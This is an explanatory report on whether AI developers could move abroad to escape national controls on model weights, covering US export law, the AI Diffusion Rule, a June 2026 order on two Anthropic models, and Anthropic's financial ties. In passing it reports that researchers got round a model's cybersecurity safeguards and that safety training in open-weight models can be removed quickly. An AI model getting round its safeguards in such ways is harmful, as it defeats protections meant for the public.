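# Could AI developers move abroad to escape national controls on model weights?

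## What weight controls are, and what a developer would have to move

An AI model consists of a design, the code that implements it, and a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting them to improve its outputs. Most of what the finished model can do depends on these weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model without the developer's permission. A weight control is a national rule that restricts a developer's freedom to publish the weights, send them abroad, or give foreigners access to them.

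A government can enforce such a rule only against people and things within its reach, and companies can move. So anyone who drafts a weight control has to ask whether a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability) could escape it by moving to another country. As far as anyone has reported, no frontier developer has yet left a country for this reason, so the evidence has to come from AI companies that moved or considered moving under other pressures, and from older industries such as encryption and finance.

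### Why nobody can take weights back

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, made the case for singling out weights. A model's design and code are often public already, or a competitor can work them out, but without trained weights the model produces gibberish. Producing an advanced model's weights takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, but anyone with access to the weights can copy them using ordinary computer equipment. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, that a thief who has the weights no longer needs the chips.

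Many leading developers keep their weights on servers they control and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Because the customer never receives the weights, the developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse, or switch the model off. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses this control when it publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines. It also can't rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May 2026 in which people removed such safeguards quickly and easily.

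The state can punish a release but, like the developer, cannot reverse it, so a limit on publication has to work beforehand. This makes relocation a harder problem here than in, say, taxation. A company that moves to avoid a tax has to stay away for as long as it wants to avoid it, whereas a developer that wants to publish a model needs to be out of reach only during the upload, although its staff may face legal consequences for years.

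If developers can leave easily, a national limit on release shifts the release to another country instead of preventing it, and the home government can no longer see what the developer is building. Arranging a business across borders so that the lighter rule applies is called regulatory arbitrage. In *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, argued against the sweeping export controls that some in Washington then favoured. He warned that they might produce "jurisdictional arbitrage" and push companies and universities to relocate their research. He named no company that had done so, so his claim is best read as a forecast. Such forecasts still influence policy, because a government that believes them may soften a rule even if every developer would have stayed.

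A related worry is that foreign developers publish weights too, which could weaken national controls even if no developer moves. Uren reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by only four to seven months in mid-2026. On that estimate, a country that restrains only its own developers is protecting a lead of a few months.

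### How an export control works

An export control is a law that requires a company to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people. In the United States, the main export controls on civilian and dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. The EAR list controlled items by number. Before exporting an item, a company looks up its number, checks whether the destination, recipient and intended use call for a licence, and looks for an exception. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the company applies for one. BIS presumes approval for some items and denial for others, which in practice settles many applications in advance. The control still applies after an item leaves the country, so a German buyer who passes a controlled American product on to Brazil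 may need a US licence.

US law can treat sharing technology within the United States as an export. When a company in California shows controlled technology to an employee who is a foreign national without permanent residence, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to that employee's country. AI laboratories hire worldwide, so a strict reading would require them to get licences for their own research meetings. Khawam describes an order of June 2026 that took this approach, requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have two of Anthropic's models.

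The EAR also have a large gap for open weights. Technology and software count as "published" once the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on, and published material, with some exceptions, falls outside the regulations. This exclusion makes sense for journal articles and public code, since licensing what foreigners can already read adds no security. But for weights it has an odd result. A developer that sends its weights to one partner in Singapore has made an export and may need a licence, yet it may need none to post the same file on a public website, where anyone can download it, including that partner.

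A government that wants to stop publication therefore has to remove weights from the exclusion or write a different kind of law. In the United States, either course raises a free-speech question under the Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections however the courts rule.

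### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has written one general rule for weights, and it never took practical effect. BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also created a new control number, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning for a special task, counted towards the total. Heim put the computing cost of such a run at more than $100 million.

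The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability. BIS said it set the threshold high because developers already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so controlling those would have achieved nothing. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a model above the threshold to any destination. BIS would presume approval for 18 allied countries and denial for the rest of the world, because it reasoned that a single leak of weights could be permanent. An exception let companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country store weights in most other countries too, provided the data centre met set security standards. These companies could also show the weights to their foreign employees without a licence. BIS placed no new restrictions on access through an API.

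Open weights were exempt. BIS judged that "for now" the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks, and noted that no open model was known to have crossed the threshold. The exemption had two extensions:

- A company could train a published model further, up to a limit, without bringing it under the control. The limit was 2×10^25 operations or a quarter of the original training, whichever was higher.
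- Closed models no more capable than the best open model were free as well, since nobody has a reason to steal a model that is worse than one they can download. As open models improved, the control would have retreated ahead of them.

The rule therefore provides limited evidence about relocation. It gave developers that wanted to publish their weights no reason to leave, but burdened those that wanted to keep their weights secret and run them from data centres abroad.

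US export law has long had "foreign direct product" rules, which bring an item made abroad under US control because American technology went into making it, and the Diffusion Rule extended this idea to model weights. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), treats a cluster of computers as a plant and the weights as its product. If a major component of the plant, such as its chips, was a listed item under the EAR, the weights were subject to the EAR too, wherever the training had happened. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other hardware did not remove the weights from US control. An American developer that moved to Brazil and trained a new frontier model there on American chips would still have needed US permission to send the closed weights to a third country. It would also have lost the exception it had at home, because its headquarters would no longer have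 been in the allied group.

BIS also warned cloud companies, which rent out computing power, that they risked aiding an illegal export if they helped train a model above the threshold for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was outside the allied group. BIS said they should ask such customers what they planned to do with the weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month, the Under Secretary of Commerce, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a simpler replacement. BIS did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026, and wrote in *Addressing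 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it "has never been enforced". The rule therefore provides no evidence of what developers do when a weight control binds them.

### Weight controls in December 2026

The November rule deleted control number 4E091, which covered model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States now has no standing export control written specifically for weights. The June order on Anthropic's models applied to only that company and has since been lifted. Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will supply large amounts of computing power to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS kept the worldwide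 foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

China has drafted its own control. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft of 16 October 2026 would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through an API.

Limits on open weights are under discussion in both capitals. Uren reports that in July 2026 US officials threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies accused of copying American models and to put them on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms to which nobody may send controlled American items without a licence. These threats did not restrict what an American developer may publish. An unnamed source told the news site Axios that every few months leading American laboratories or their allies ask the administration to ban open-weight models.

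How well any weight control would work is in dispute. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have historically done much worse than controls on physical goods. Weights are as easy to copy as any software, but training a frontier model requires far more chips than writing an encryption program, which a programmer can do on a laptop. Whether weight controls would do as badly as software controls depends largely on whether the ease of copying or the need for chips matters more. For a developer thinking of leaving, the need for chips may matter a good deal.

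### Four things to move, four links to cut

An AI company can move abroad in several ways. It can move its incorporation, or legal home, which is mostly paperwork. But the recent US rules on chips apply according to where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Moving staff is slower, since people have families and need visas. The company can move its training runs without moving staff, because engineers in one country can run a cluster in another. Or it can move only the publication of the weights, by having someone abroad upload them. This is the easiest move, but the file has to get abroad first, and under a rule like the one of January 2025, sending a closed model's weights out of the country is itself an export.

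On the other side are the legal links, the facts that give a state authority over a developer:

- **People.** A state can give orders to its citizens and residents, executives included, and can prosecute them if they disobey. Citizenship goes with a person who emigrates.
- **Technology.** A state can claim authority over products made abroad with its technology, as the Diffusion Rule did for weights trained on listed chips.
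- **Territory.** Offices, data centres and bank accounts inside the country are open to court orders and seizure, and the state can forbid acts that take place there. The president has a further power in a declared emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows him to block transactions with a foreign interest.
- **Customers.** A state can make obedience the price of selling in its market. This works even on companies that were never based there.

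A link only gives a state a basis for a rule. US law has not used the technology link to weights since November 2026, though Congress or BIS could restore it.

A single move may change little. Suppose the United States bans the publication of weights above some threshold, and a San Francisco developer called Alder wants to publish anyway. Alder's lawyers set up a holding company in Dublin, and the shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the new parent, so on paper Alder now belongs to an Irish company. Its 800 engineers, most of them American citizens or residents, still work in the same office. Its next model trains in Texas on American chips, and American businesses still provide most of its revenue. When one of the engineers uploads the weights, a US resident is sending a file made with US technology from a US server, for a company that depends on US customers. Moving Alder's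 incorporation has cut none of the four links. Training the model in Ireland as well would weaken the link of territory, but the other three would remain.

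## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

The United States has used export law once to restrict a frontier developer's finished models. The order named only Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and lasted 18 days, so it is poor evidence of what a developer would do under a permanent control. Its terms are more useful because they show which moves abroad would have failed.

### Eighteen days in June

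Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic did not publish the weights of either model.

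At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg News, which saw a copy, reported its terms in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick gave no reasons. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Officials considered the flaw grave, but Anthropic thought it was minor.

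Under US export law, "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any company incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a customer in Toronto, a student in Boston on a visa, and Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the company would obey, but that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, HSF Kramer notes.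 If another such order came, the company might be able to cut off only foreigners.

Anthropic negotiated over the order instead of suing, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate dispute. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

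As concessions, Anthropic trained a stricter safety filter and, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, promised to search its own systems for weaknesses, tell the government about misuse, and involve officials in later releases. OpenAI received no order, but at the government's request it first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model to only about 20 organisations, all approved by the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

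### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually involves. Kessler told Congress that such a letter also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

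BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Anthropic order was new in its breadth, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

The letter had two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

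- **15 CFR 744.22**, a section of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, among them China and Russia.
- **50 USC 4817**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

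The military-intelligence provision is an awkward basis for a worldwide ban. Commerce could argue that only a ban on all foreigners would keep out a Chinese agency, since it can get an account through a front company in any country. But Lutnick didn't make that argument in the letter or identify the military-intelligence use he feared. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for extending that finding to every foreign person regardless of country.

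Lutnick did not rely on the AI Diffusion Rule's control number for weights, although it was still in the regulations in June.

### Is a prompt an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the text goes to a server, where the model computes an answer and sends it back. The weights stay on the server. An export licence can be required only if something in this exchange counts as an export. For that, either the model must leave the United States or someone must "release" controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country (a deemed export).

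BIS's own past positions count against the order. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website in June. In a 2016 rule, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses, BIS added that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has.

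Commerce has at least two replies. One relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can give the rival much of the model's ability, selling them looks a little like handing over the model. Harvard Law Review has a good counterexample from ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet the EAR do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export of the source code.

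The other reply is that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off a Canadian who wants help with a contract only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick also applied the licence requirement to the models and did not mention particular outputs.

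The case for controlling weights is much stronger, because whoever receives them has the model itself. Sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, but notes that a control on them alone would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.

Even the control of weights is legally arguable. Mayer Brown observes that information counts as technology under the EAR only if it is required for the development, production or use of some item, and Lutnick never said which item these models were required for. But the Diffusion Rule gave weights their own entry on the control list, and BIS could do that again. The doubts about prompts therefore offer little reassurance to a developer that wants to take its weights abroad.

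On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, DC, over the order. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the judge to set the order aside, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the statute. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little to set aside. No ruling has been reported, so the government's argument that a prompt can be an export remains unsettled.

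### What moving abroad would have changed

If Anthropic had responded to the letter by moving the two models to an office in London, it would have been exporting the weights, which would have required the licence it lacked. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* makes the same point about any controlled item that a departing company takes with it.

The order would still have applied to a copy of the weights already in London. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions the order covered, including sending a model from one foreign country to another and transferring it within a single foreign country. The London office would have needed permission from the US government to pass the weights to a data centre in Paris or to another company in London.

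Changing the company's legal home would have made things worse. A new British parent would have been a foreign person, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to give its own parent the weights. Moving staff would not have helped either, because the order treated a British engineer the same way in San Francisco as in London. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, though the order exempted those who had become citizens or permanent residents.

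The order thus depended on where the technology came from and on the recipient's nationality, and hardly at all on where the developer had its office. Moving abroad in response would also have been too slow, since Anthropic shut the models down within hours of receiving the letter.

It is harder to say whether a developer could escape US controls by training its next model abroad from the start. Lutnick's letter named two models that already existed in the United States, so it doesn't show how the government would handle a successor that had never been there. Control over such a model would depend on whether US law treated it as a product of American technology, as the Diffusion Rule did.

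The other gap is publication. The military-intelligence provision applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published software generally is not. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on a public website on 9 June, it could plausibly have argued that the letter did not apply to them, and in any case it could not have disabled copies that others had downloaded. It is unclear whether posting them after 12 June would have been lawful. Anthropic did not want to publish weights, because it sells access to its models and believed that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general use. For a developer committed to open weights, though, this gap would matter far more than having an office in London.

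### Responses abroad

Neither Anthropic nor any other developer is reported to have moved its incorporation, staff, training runs or publication of weights because of the order. Foreign politicians talked about building alternatives to American AI, and foreign developers advertised their existing ones.

The shutdown had cut off close allies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected the political reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Britain and Singapore. The European Commission had already published a large plan for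 domestic chips and data centres on 3 June, before the order. India was debating a $5 billion fund for its own AI. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) still said only that the episode had "reportedly renewed efforts" abroad to depend less on American technology.

Companies were quicker. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 13 June, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published one built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 22 June the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched a system called Fugu, promising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" (*Sakana Fugu*). The Beijing security firm 360 Security presented a tool for finding software flaws as a rival to Mythos, but its founder conceded that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind American ones in basic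 capability.

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the releases by Z.ai, Rio and Sakana as deliberate responses to the order. The marketing probably was a response, but the models can't have been, because a competitive model takes too long to train. Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready when Lutnick signed his letter. A Sakana spokesperson called the timing of its launch "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026).

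Export controls could still affect Sakana's Fugu, despite the company's promise of freedom from them. Fugu passes parts of a task to other companies' models and can switch to another if one becomes unavailable. If the US government restricted several leading American models at once, Fugu would have fewer good ones to choose from. Ren Ito, one of Sakana's founders, said that "US models remain important to Asia".

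## British and German approaches to Anthropic, and what keeps it in the United States

Foreign politicians began inviting Anthropic to leave the United States three months before the June order, during a quarrel between the company and the Pentagon over what the US military could do with Claude. The quarrel didn't concern publishing weights or sending them abroad, so it can't show whether a weight control would drive a developer out, but it does show what foreign governments can offer. Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so figures are now available for many of the things that tie it to the United States.

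### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic was one of four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop the two restrictions, and chief executive Dario Amodei refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had until then reserved for foreign firms such as Huawei. Hours later, OpenAI signed the deal that Anthropic had turned down, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts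 $60 billion at risk*.

Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Axios pointed out that, taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it runs on. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) called such a ban a death sentence for any company that relies on Amazon and Nvidia. The designation that took effect in March was much narrower. It restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

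Moving abroad would have done little to protect Anthropic from the broader threat. The company would have needed Nvidia's chips as much in Munich as in San Francisco, and Nvidia would still have wanted to keep its military customers. A move also would not have won back the Pentagon's business, since the Pentagon would hardly trust a German military supplier more than an American one.

The Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in San Francisco blocked the blacklisting in March, and in August a federal judge there found one of the two designations unlawful. An appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough grounds to consider keeping Claude in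 its systems a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of mid-November the September ruling still stood.

### What Germany and Britain offered

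The German offer came from one politician. Matthias Mieves, the digital policy spokesman of the Social Democrats, the junior party in Germany's governing coalition, wrote in March to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. According to DW's *AI* (2026), a report by the German public broadcaster, he made three proposals:

- Europe should offer Anthropic a new base in a major city, such as Berlin, Paris or Munich.
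- European investors, among them pension funds and other public bodies, should form an alliance to put money into the company.
- The Commission and leading European governments should guarantee to work with Anthropic in future.

Mieves had considered premises, capital and customers, but none of the three proposals would have supplied chips or data centres. He told DW that the plan had little chance of working and that he wanted to provoke a debate. Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, called the plan a very nice idea but doubted it was realistic. He said that Anthropic's main investors included Amazon and Google, and that the company was so closely tied to American cloud services and capital markets that a move might endanger its contracts and cash. Anthropic did not answer DW's requests for comment.

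The British approach had government backing and was more modest. Officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology drew up proposals for a larger London office and a dual listing, with Anthropic's shares trading in London as well as on an American exchange. AI News (2026), a trade publication, reported in April that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office supported the effort and that officials would present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May. Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain and had appointed former prime minister Rishi Sunak as a senior adviser the year before.

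Britain proposed that Anthropic list its shares in London and expand its office there, but neither step would have taken the company out of reach of American law. A Delaware company can list in London and remain a Delaware company, though it must then follow British disclosure rules as well as American ones. A bigger London office puts more people abroad, but the parent company, the weights and the computers can all stay where they are.

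Britain has that branch, but there is no sign that Anthropic has moved its head office there. The company was expanding abroad anyway, and was opening an office in Sydney, its fourth in the Asia-Pacific region. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its share sale, describes it as a Delaware corporation with its principal offices in San Francisco. The following month it listed its shares on Nasdaq in New York.

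### Capital

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May. Anthropic (2026) reports that at its November listing, investors bought $93.5 billion of shares, nearly all newly issued, and seven companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC) bought another $26 billion in a private sale. The company took in more than $210 billion in about nine months. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the listing as the largest in history. The alliance Mieves had in mind would have had to match such sums, or at least persuade the existing investors to stay.

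A company can raise money in America without being based there. Arm, the British chip designer, listed on Nasdaq in 2023 and kept its headquarters in Cambridge. Anthropic could in principle do the same with a British parent company, and American funds could still buy its shares. The need for American capital therefore ties Anthropic to the United States less than Abbou suggested, at least if the US government doesn't object to the move. If the company left to defy a US rule, investors would have to consider whether the government might retaliate, and they would pay less for the shares or not buy them at all.

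Anthropic's large shareholders could not vote down a move abroad. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company at the listing and Google held 13.4 percent. All of that stock is non-voting. The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through a single special share, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. If the founders and the trust wanted to leave, Amazon and Google would have to rely on their position as suppliers to stop them.

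### Computing and the cloud companies

Long contracts tie Anthropic to two American cloud providers. It has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, gives a total of $895.4 billion for all the company's purchase commitments and leases as of the November amendment to the company's filing. About half of that is due before 2031.

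None of this forbids Anthropic from moving its headquarters, though it would have the same obligations in London or Munich. But if it became a British company and Washington then barred it from American data centres, it would still owe Google and Amazon more than $230 billion while paying another supplier for replacement capacity, unless its contracts excuse it when a government intervenes. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, against revenue of $17.0 billion.

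Google and Amazon have data centres in many countries, so Anthropic's contracts with them tie it to two American companies more than to the United States itself. Its deal with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Leaving that deal would therefore cost Anthropic far less than leaving its commitments to Google and Amazon.

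The cloud companies also sell Claude. Many customers buy it through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Lichtenberg reports that these sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. If the three companies stopped offering Claude, Anthropic could try to sell to the same customers directly, but it would have to persuade each one's purchasing department, while customers could still buy rival models through their existing cloud accounts.

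The same few firms supply Anthropic's computers, bring in customers and own a large part of the company. A relocation might go smoothly with their support, but if it put them in trouble with the US government, Anthropic could lose its computing capacity and much of its revenue at once.

### Customers and government contracts

The Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost was small compared with the rest of its business. It was worth at most $200 million, equal to 0.6 percent of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17.0 billion in the third.

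Anthropic had told the court that the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue at risk. It may well have lost some of that, since cautious firms could have avoided Claude even when they weren't required to. But demand grew so fast that any losses don't show in its total revenue, and a company growing at that rate in its home market has little commercial reason to leave. A year of falling sales would have been a better test of whether government pressure could drive it abroad.

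It is harder to establish how much of the revenue comes from the United States. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the country, as Malay Mail (2025) reported, but use is a poor guide to revenue because each individual subscriber brings in very little. Customers that each spent at least $100,000 a year brought in 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026, and by Fried's account half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, spend that much.

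A foreign company can sell to American businesses, as Arm does. The customer figures measure how much Anthropic would lose if the US government made obeying its rules a condition of selling in the US market.

### Staff and visas

Anthropic's revenue of $6.6 million per employee implies a workforce of several thousand, so the 200 or so people in Britain are a small part of it. Moving the rest would be slow, and many would refuse. But Anthropic's staff tie it to the United States less than the staff of most American companies do, because of where they come from. If up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, as Graylin and Rosenwasser say, many of them can live and work in another country without needing permission. Others have become US citizens and would need a visa to work in London, like any other American.

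US immigration policy gives the foreign employees some reason to look elsewhere. The main work visa for skilled foreigners is the H-1B, which an employer requests for a particular person. Congress caps the number of new H-1Bs for most private employers, so a lottery decides who may apply. In September 2025 the Trump administration added a $100,000 fee for certain petitions. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down in June 2026, although another judge had upheld it. The government appealed, and court orders were still blocking collection in late October, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The administration has also proposed a separate $103,265 fee, which would be added to the first if both survive.

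Other rich countries run schemes that are easier on the applicant:

- **Britain** has a Global Talent visa for recognised or promising specialists, who need no job offer and can change employers freely. Its ordinary Skilled Worker visa does need an approved employer and a minimum salary.
- **Most EU countries** issue the Blue Card to graduates and some experienced specialists with a job offer above a set salary. After a year, holders can move to another participating country under simplified rules.
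- **Canada** has a Global Talent Stream for employers hiring specialised technical staff, which the government designed to deliver work permits in about two weeks.

These differences can decide where a single researcher takes a job, but the money is trivial for Anthropic. Rahman reports that the company won approval for 219 H-1B workers between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Paying both fees for all of them would have cost about $45 million, roughly what Anthropic earned every six hours in the third quarter of 2026. The 219 exclude employees on other visas, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap.

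Even a rich company can't buy its way past a visa refusal. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", though it named no case in which this had happened. The warning was plausible, because the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a programme that many foreign workers must complete to get permanent residence. The government also wants to end the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay in the country after losing a job.

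If the government did act against Anthropic's foreign staff, the easiest response would be to move only the affected people to London, Toronto or Zurich. That would fit well with the British proposal for a larger office. But Anthropic's corporate home, contracts and servers would remain under US jurisdiction, so its weights would still be subject to any US control.

### Whether other developers have the same ties

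OpenAI's position is similar. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion and was preparing its own share listing, iAfrica reported. Microsoft is both a large shareholder and a major supplier of its computing, much as Amazon and Google are for Anthropic. OpenAI has also promised to make London its biggest research centre outside the United States, but has kept its headquarters in San Francisco. It had no quarrel with Washington when it made that promise, and it took over the Pentagon work that Anthropic had refused. This weakens the case that Anthropic's British office is a first step towards leaving, since American developers open offices in London to hire researchers who live there.

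Google DeepMind shows that frontier research doesn't have to happen in California. DeepMind was a London company when Google bought it in 2014, and it has remained a leading laboratory there. But its British staff work for an American parent, which the United States can reach through its headquarters, property and market.

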